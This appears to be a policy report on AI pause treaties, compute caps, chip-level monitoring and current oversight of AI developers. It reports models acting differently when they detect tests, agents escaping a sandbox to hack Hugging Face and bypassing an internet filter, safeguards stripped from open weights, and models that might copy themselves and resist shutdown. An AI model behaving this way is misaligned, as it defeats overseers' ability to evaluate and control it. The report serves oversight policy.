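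Even when monitoring deters a breakout in this model, a country that tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, over three times the most that either would pay for. A 32 per cent chance of detection might satisfy a government that was sure its rival had calculated the same payoffs, but it should not satisfy one that feared a single successful breakout could be catastrophic.

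### What the dates depend on

Gan states that the dates illustrate the model and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Small changes in the assumptions change the dates a lot.

| Change to the main example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
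| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60 per cent of control in a race | Month 2.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never possible |

When monitoring costs half as much, the game no longer applies by month 31.8, so cooperation does not actually fail then. So little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed.

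Safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. The follower normally builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. If the agreement required it to match that rate, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause would fall by 32 per cent. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game, which raises the payoff from a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain from cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

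The window shrinks regardless of the payoffs because of the assumption that compute keeps growing while capabilities stand still. The date when cooperation fails does depend on the payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of real countries.

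The most questionable assumption is that a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start and goes undetected for all 36 months overtakes the leader. But the leader then restarts with much greater research capacity and still reaches the final milestone, AI better than the best human scientists in every field, before the follower. If all that matters is reaching that milestone first, the follower's breakout fails even without monitoring. The result therefore matters most if a country could use a temporary lead to do lasting harm, for example by disabling its rival's data centres.

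Gan also assumes that the leader has a fixed 12 months to exploit its own breakout before the follower must respond. If growing compute shortens that window too, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. It ends at the same time for two countries with equal models and compute.

The payoffs also affect whether the other side believes a threat to restart, and the threat is useful only if it does. The risk of catastrophe in a race is 40 per cent in the game but 80 per cent in Gan's simulation of the AI Futures scenario. At 80 per cent, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather wait than race, so detection would not deter anyone. The Allies' inspectors in Germany had the same problem once nobody was willing to punish violations. In the simulation, safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months.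 Cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4.

Some of Gan's simplifications make the agreement look too fragile. If a pause reduced demand for chips, as AI Impacts expects, compute would grow more slowly than Gan assumes. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, Gan's formula for two equal countries would put the end of cooperation at roughly month 22 instead of month 12.4.

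Gan's assumption that algorithms don't improve during the pause makes the cap look too strong. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, and these gains counted as extra compute, effective compute would double about every 3.3 months. That is close to the three-month doubling case, in which cooperation ends at month 10.9.

### What an overseer would have to renew

A fixed compute threshold loses its effect as algorithms improve, so it would need regular cuts. The treaty could make these automatic by lowering the threshold by a set factor each year unless the United States and China both voted to stop. Either country could then veto a halt to the cuts, which would preserve the cap's effect rather than its number. If the factor were 3, a cap of 10^24 operations would fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. If the factor were set too high because algorithmic progress was overestimated,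 the cap would forbid harmless training, so the technical body would still need to test models near the threshold and correct it.

The overseer would also have to update its list of restricted research as new methods appeared, since a list written in 2026 might not cover a later advance as important as the transformer. Without these updates, the scheduled cuts to the compute cap could be too slow.

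In Gan's example, monitoring must rise by nearly 70 per cent in the first 18 months, even if nobody cheats. The IAEA could reduce its inspections in Japan because the country's nuclear material did not become much easier to turn into a bomb each year. An AI overseer could reduce the cost with monitoring built into chips, but it could not safely cut monitoring just because a country had a clean record. It would also need to keep a restart plan ready, since a delay of two months brings the end of cooperation forward by eight months.

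Limiting the number of chips would address the cause more directly. In Gan's model, the response window stops shrinking if compute stops growing. A treaty could let factories replace worn-out chips but not add to the total, much as the naval powers capped total tonnage as well as the size of each ship. This would be more restrictive than a cap on training runs, because it would also limit how many people could use existing AI. But it might be necessary for a pause of several years, such as the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

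All these measures would look like punishment to a developer that had obeyed every rule. Even an overseer that had come to trust the developer would have to lower its threshold and send more inspectors, and explain that the reason was technical progress, not the developer's conduct. Governments would find these tighter limits easier to accept if they agreed on the schedule at the start, while they still distrusted each other enough to want it.

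## How AI models and chips differ from weapons

Even a compute cap that tightened on schedule would work only if the overseer could find the chips and stop forbidden models from spreading. Chips are easier to limit than many weapons because they are expensive and few firms make them. Models are harder to limit than any weapon in the historical cases because anyone who has one can copy it. Many people also want chips and models for ordinary work, as they did German steel, but not tanks or battleships.

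### Counting chips

In 2025, training even a moderately important AI system cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Harack and colleagues, while a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware might be enough to create a cyberweapon. Spending many millions of dollars is hard to hide, so a limit on large training runs should last longer than one on cyberweapons.

Chips can be counted most reliably at the factory. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Smugglers leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to let inspectors count the chips in military data centres. A government that expected a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand. States will miss more chips the longer they wait to start counting.

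Counting chips also doesn't show what they are doing. An army with 200 tanks complies with a limit of 200, but a data centre with 10,000 chips might be answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors could not check millions of chips often enough to know what they were being used for. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that even if they could, a state could change its software after the inspectors left. Several proposals therefore put the monitoring inside the chip.

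### Building a limit into the chip

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so it could keep track of the chip's work. It would sign its reports with a secret key so that others could check they were genuine. The guarantee processors in a data centre would then combine their reports into one statement, for example that a training run had used fewer than 10^24 operations. The developer would not have to reveal its methods or the exact total.

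The same device could enforce a cap by blocking any run above the threshold unless the developer held a current licence. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would erase the key, and the chip could no longer sign reports that anyone would accept. Manufacturers could also have the sensors blow microscopic fuses and ruin the chip.

The rules would be software, and whoever could sign an update could change them. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that would be. It might be the chip's owner, or a treaty might require signatures from several key states or from a large majority of members, so that no single government could lift the cap on existing chips, even if its own companies owned them. The device could also require an update every three months, for example, and stop the chip if none came.

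But if routine updates needed every key state's signature, any of those states could shut down the others' data centres by refusing to sign. This veto would be much more powerful than the one the Soviet Union held over changes to Austria's treaty. Petrie and colleagues discuss rules that include "irrevocably allowed workloads", which could protect ordinary uses from such a veto.

The limit would last only while factories kept building the device into new chips. Companies replace AI chips every few years as better ones appear. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make chips could gradually leave the agreement by making them without the device. If the world's compute quadrupled every year, as Gan assumes, then at most a quarter of it would still have the device one year after factories stopped fitting it, and at most a sixteenth after two years. An overseer that had come to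 trust a developer could let this happen without repealing anything, perhaps to make the next generation of chips cheaper.

Much of the system has not been built yet. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues reported that the security features on AI chips did not yet cover work spread across many chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. They also found no suitable standard for protecting AI chips against tampering. They wanted researchers to develop an open-source guarantee processor and methods for proving how a developer had trained a model. They thought reaching a very high standard could take several years. In August 2026 Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it could withstand attacks by a state.

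Harack and colleagues likewise judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, overseers could use locks, seals, cameras and inspectors. Barnett suggests that rivals who did not trust these measures might have to switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. This would also stop the permitted uses, making the limit much more expensive to keep.

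### Models cannot be recalled

The Allied inspectors could reduce Germany's arsenal by destroying guns, but deleting an AI model leaves its copies intact. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, because they spread a model across many chips and regularly save its progress. Even a perfect log of these copies would not rule out others, because an attacker might have reconstructed the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

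A model is also much easier to run than to train. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. If an overseer failed to stop a developer from training a dangerous model, it would then have to monitor far smaller clusters.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. Developers have since tried to make this harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI retrained its open gpt-oss models to be harmful and found that they still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. But the report adds that bad actors can still disable safeguards through retraining, and that there is little evidence on how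 well protections work in practice.

Lifting a limit on publishing models may therefore be irreversible. A government could bring back the ban after a disaster, but it would apply only to models that nobody had yet published. Snapback in Iran likewise restored the legal limits without removing the enriched uranium. But inspectors could have weighed that uranium if Iran had let them in, whereas no inspector could account for every copy of a published model.

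An overseer that understands this has a reason to keep a ban on publishing model weights even for a developer it trusts. But a single release by any developer can make the same ban look pointless elsewhere. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act if necessary. This approach works only if the government notices a dangerous capability before someone publishes a model that has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open models lag about a year behind closed ones, so the government may get some warning if the developers of closed models share what they find.

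An overseer could make release more reversible by letting a developer sell access to a model without publishing the weights. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips that would encrypt the weights so that only other approved chips could use them. If the model proved dangerous, the overseer could withdraw its approval, unless someone had already stolen a usable copy.

### Limits on something people want to use

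A country that gives up tanks in peacetime loses little income, whereas a developer that gives up a more capable model loses sales, and its customers lose the benefits of using it. A fixed limit therefore causes greater losses as AI becomes more useful. West German shipyards similarly lost export orders in the 1970s, but most West Germans would not have used the warships themselves.

Barnett expects businesses, armed forces and households to become dependent on AI, and notes that investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. AI companies already lobby against regulation and will have more to spend as they grow. They might also use their own models to influence public opinion. Barnett cites one case in which a company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. People would lose less under Barnett's preferred limit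 because they could keep using existing models, but they would still give up further improvements. But Barnett thinks job losses or misuse could weaken public support for AI.

Overseers may also need the models to carry out inspections, whereas the Allies needed German steel but could inspect Germany without it. Petrie and colleagues suggest having the latest AI coding systems write the software that verifies how chips are used, and having other AI systems check it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, and calls for ways to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy. If a government's inspectors relied on a developer's models, suspending that developer could halt the inspections. A model evaluating another from the same family might also share its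 faults.

Overseers of AI face the same problem with expertise as Boeing's overseers did. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. Outside experts do not have to depend on those companies for money. METR, an independent evaluator, raised about $71 million in half a year from foundations and individuals, according to 新智元's *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). But outside experts still need the companies' permission to test models before release, unless the law gives them the right to test them.

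### Trust in a developer and trust in its next model

An overseer that trusts a country with tanks can usually trust it with the next kind of tank, because crews control their tanks. But an AI developer may be honest about its plans and still be wrong about how its next model will behave.

Anthropic's assessments of its Claude models suggest that newer ones do not always behave better. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned (it more often behaved as its developers intended) than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less well aligned than recent models in the more capable Opus and Mythos classes. It also rated Mythos 5 as slightly less well aligned than the earlier Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's judgement that the overall risk from misalignment was "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". These differences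 are small and Anthropic measured them itself, but an overseer that relaxed its checks because of one model's record would be guessing how the next one would behave.

Testing each new model is an imperfect solution because models sometimes recognise the tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that models sometimes reasoned that they were being tested, and that this could make them behave better. Later models seem to do this more. 新智元 reports that Apollo found GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, voicing this suspicion in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the previous generation. This account is second-hand, and counting voiced suspicions misses some cases, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of a test.

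Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability to tell tests from real use more directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one random record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so about 89 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

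A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Telling Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The research took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result is right, an overseer that had found that telling Fable 5.1 about a test made little difference to its behaviour could not assume the same of the next version.

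OpenAI found the opposite error, a test that understated how well models behave. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. This may be partly because the models misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions.

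An overseer therefore cannot correct its results by assuming that every model is somewhat worse than it looks, because the overseer may not know whether the results are too favourable or too harsh. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which saying that a test was under way had little effect on models' behaviour, but also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

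The same paper describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. An overseer would need access to the model's internals to do this, and the developer's records to compare test results with real use. Needing these would make the overseer more dependent on the developer unless it had a legal right to them.

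### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett asks whether governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe further development was too dangerous. *The Closing Window* identifies 15 ways they might lose this ability, in four groups covering chips, training limits, dangerous models and politics.

| Route | Evidence or reasoning | Can governments reverse it? |
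|---|---|---|
| They lose track of existing chips | Smuggling, and rapid growth in the number of chips in smaller countries | With difficulty |
| They lose track of new chips | Few firms make them now, but production could spread | With difficulty |
| Developers defeat chip monitoring | Monitoring is at the prototype stage | Yes |
| Developers train across many small clusters | Large companies and small groups publish methods for this | With difficulty |
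| Algorithms improve | Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 3 to 60 times | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI, or longer running times, make training limits less useful | "Reasoning" models already gain from longer running times | Almost impossible |
| Limits on research fail | Researchers could move abroad, or AI could replace them | With difficulty |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Companies keep building more capable models, and nobody can prove deletion | Almost impossible |
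| Its weights leak or someone publishes them | A small cluster could run it | Almost impossible |
| A dangerous model spreads by itself | Future models might copy themselves and resist shutdown | Almost impossible |
| Society depends on AI | Investment already assumes further progress | With difficulty |
| AI companies become too influential | They already lobby against regulation | Yes |
| States refuse inspections | Military sites are sensitive, though Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections | Yes |
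| Nobody will punish violations | Leaders may be unwilling to use force | Yes |
| Power spreads beyond the United States and China, or they go to war | More states would have to agree, or diplomacy would collapse | With difficulty |

All five routes that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve knowledge or models. Governments can pass laws against lobbying, resume inspections or, with more effort, find hidden chips, but they cannot make people forget a better algorithm. This suggests that an overseer should be more reluctant to relax limits on research and on training dangerous models than to relax limits it could restore later.

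Chip smuggling, better algorithms and research on distributed training are already happening, but a model that spreads by itself and cannot be stopped is a prediction about future systems. Barnett admits that nobody knows how far any of these developments can go before restraint becomes impossible. This uncertainty is a reason to act early if the potential harm is large enough, but it also means that governments cannot tell how much time they have. Barnett's standard is also demanding. Comprehensive monitoring would matter less to governments willing to accept more risk, such as those that rely on lawsuits or company reports.

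### The sceptics' case

CNAS describes sceptics who think AI will be exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose civilian technology, too many people have it, and nobody can agree on what counts as AI. "No gas" was a clear rule for armies, but "no AI" would be more like telling nineteenth-century states not to industrialise. A missile guided by AI may also look the same as one without it. Harack and colleagues add a pessimistic reading of history, in which states have never significantly restrained an important military technology that had no substitute.

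CNAS accepts that banning all military AI is probably unrealistic but thinks states could limit particular uses. States restricted exploding bullets and poison gas even though both came from general-purpose chemistry. Everyone knew what a submarine was, but early limits on submarines and bombers still failed, mainly because of how those weapons worked in war.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium. They want governments to track sales, add location checks to chips and verify that owners have taken obsolete ones out of service. But they propose these measures to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. To restrain the great powers, they rely on each state's fear that rivals would sabotage its AI projects. Their plan therefore offers little evidence that the United States or China would accept a limit on itself.

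The sceptics are most convincing about limits on use. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip cannot detect whether a user searching a computer system for flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. A cap on training avoids much of this problem because it only requires counting operations, not defining AI or judging intentions. It is also easier to enforce while dangerous models need huge data centres. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, then ten years from now a single H100 could match today's 10^24-operation training run in under five hours. So even if the sceptics are wrong about a compute cap in 2026, they could be right about it by 2036.

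## Limits on AI developers in force today

The limits on AI developers in late 2026 are mostly promises by the companies, arrangements that let outsiders monitor them, and laws that make them assess risks and report incidents. No government yet caps the compute a developer may use to train a model. Several of the existing limits followed incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into real computer systems.

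The best-known incident began in July as a security test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke out of an offline environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls this one of 80 known incidents in Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI describes a more mundane one, in which a configuration mistake gave models internet access during an outside test that was supposed to be offline. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real one, apparently mistaking it for part of the test.

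Reuters adds that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them. A developer may therefore have a clean public record only because nobody outside the company has looked for breakouts. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it said it would lean towards transparency even when unsure how much an incident mattered.

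### Promises the companies can change themselves

In February 2026, Anthropic issued a new version of its safety policy that dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change because of competition, which was also why Japanese arms makers argued against their export ban. The change did not depend on anyone trusting Anthropic more, and no government had to agree to it.

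OpenAI has paused training several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an agent in training bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI set no date, and it alone would judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

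Pausing lets rivals gain ground, so a developer's willingness to pause is some evidence of its sincerity. OpenAI's pause is weaker evidence because regulators and the press were watching, and continuing might have hurt the company more than pausing did.

OpenAI has also made some promises that it probably cannot drop on its own. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow its restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that the two officials obtained. In the group's view, the most important is that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

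OpenAI accepted limits as a condition of Delaware and California agreeing to its restructuring, much as West Germany accepted arms limits as a condition of joining NATO. But the two states had the most leverage over OpenAI before they agreed. To enforce the limits, they now have to notice when directors let money influence a safety decision, which is hard to see from outside the boardroom.

### Promises to the White House

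In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release. The commitments had no end date, but the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody could enforce the commitments, and it is now hard to say whether they have ended, because the United States has no comparable federal law but rules in the European Union and California cover some of the same ground. Nobody seems to have formally released the companies from the commitments, so if the companies have stopped treating them as binding, this is a case of erosion.

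A Trump administration executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day government review of new models' hacking abilities before release, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The order disclaims any power to license models.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The Accord is not legally enforceable either, but it seems to have had some effect within two months. When OpenAI announced its first outside assessors in November, it said that their work supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*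 interprets this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, which goes further than the sentence it quotes. The timing fits that reading, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside assessors before the Accord existed.

### What OpenAI promised its evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for them. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have done harm, for example by trying to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring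 covers every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, since Apollo notes that it arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually tested.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to take in independent evaluators with this kind of access, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for five things:

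- Evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, access and terms, with only a short, limited process for redacting secrets.
- Companies should not be able to retaliate, and evaluators' funding should survive an unflattering report.
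- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

OpenAI soon published its own terms, which set out seven principles and four areas for assessors to work on (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that a company should have time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This is common practice for software flaws, where early publication helps attackers. It is harder to justify for findings about a company's conduct, unless the delay is short.

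### What OpenAI granted

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may interview |
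| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems | METR sets its own priorities within the run, but has a narrower scope than it proposed in October |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and any further access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

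Altman had promised "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI offered "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. This is much more than outside testers usually get, but not what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's chief executive had signed the letter of minimum conditions, in a personal capacity, two months earlier.

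The biggest difference is in what assessors can learn from OpenAI's staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee cannot raise a concern with Apollo without the company knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, adds that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

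Apollo cannot publish what it hears, even from an approved employee, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two investigators of the Hugging Face attack, is unconvinced and thinks Altman promised too much and OpenAI now wants to retreat from the promise quietly. OpenAI had fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he may hold a grievance, but OpenAI's own wording supports him on the narrower point that the offer has shrunk.

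Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the assessors' staff and chooses whom they may interview. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. The first objection seems weaker to me, because an assessor with access to unreleased models could steal them, and states can likewise refuse individual IAEA inspectors. The second is more serious, because choosing the interviewees gives OpenAI some of the influence that German liaison officers had over the Allied inspectors they accompanied.

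The agreements also limit what OpenAI can withhold. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public should therefore at least learn if OpenAI blocks an important line of inquiry.

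The time outside researchers have may matter as much as their access. The three who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site over three visits. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's four months should allow more careful work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. He thinks all four assessors are good choices, though Goodfire's role looks to him a lot like contract work. He also points out that OpenAI linked the agreements to the Accord and did not mention Altman's September pledge. The pilot could still lead to the access Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

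OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and may allow more monitoring as it comes to trust them, whereas the IAEA inspected Japan less as it came to trust the country. An assessor that wants a second, deeper assessment therefore has a reason not to upset OpenAI in the first. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which reduces that incentive, but the access is itself valuable to a research group. No regulator set the terms of assessors' access or can widen them, whereas the FAA decided how much certification work to delegate to Boeing and could take it back.

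### Laws in Europe, the United States and China

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These developers must assess risks, test how their models behave under attack and report serious incidents. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the EU can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is ten times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but the Act allows larger runs and only attaches duties to them.

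The European Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, so it could respond to better algorithms. A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. That argument is about the model, so the developer's years of honest reporting would not be enough to establish it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's logic. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, so SB 53 is meant to produce better evidence for later laws. Legislators trusted companies to design their own risk management, because the companies have most of the expertise, but the law requires them to disclose it and gives public bodies power to check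 their claims.

The law therefore starts from more trust than the Allies ever had in Germany. It relies on the state having enough experts to verify what companies report. The career moves of the Carnegie report's contributors show how few such experts there are. One has since joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports under the law, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report has joined OpenAI.

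Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In May 2026, Illinois legislators passed a similar law that also requires audits from 2028.

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. When the Carnegie report appeared in November 2026, California was still putting SB 53 into effect, and some members of Congress were proposing that developers submit the most powerful models for independent security audits. Such a federal law could add to the state rules or replace them, depending on its wording.

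California's strongest action so far relies on older laws. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack. According to Reuters, he alleges that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety testing and created a public nuisance, and he is asking the court to order the company to develop and test its models safely. If the state wins, the order would apply only to OpenAI, which would need a court's permission to get out of it. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

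California also has a strong financial reason to go easy on AI companies. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, which suggests that an overseer can still take action against a company it needs, at least while the public is angry about a recent incident.

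China goes further than the American states by requiring a government security assessment before a company offers a model to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, and that the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist providers. But the rules cover political content as well as safety, so approval of a model does not mean the regulator thinks its developer could control a more powerful one.

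### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The US government has imposed one strict limit on an AI developer and since withdrawn it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the models' safeguards against hacking. It acted under export controls, which the United States had applied to AI chips but never to a model, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

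The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Such an order would also lock out engineers at leading AI companies who are not US citizens. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this would be most engineers there, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. Their estimate is too high, since many people born abroad have become US citizens.

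The restriction on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing on 1 July, describe it as already reversed, but they do not say when or why. The government may have lifted it because Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, or because customers or the company had complained. A developer would learn from the first case that fixing the problem gets a limit lifted, and from the second that complaining does.

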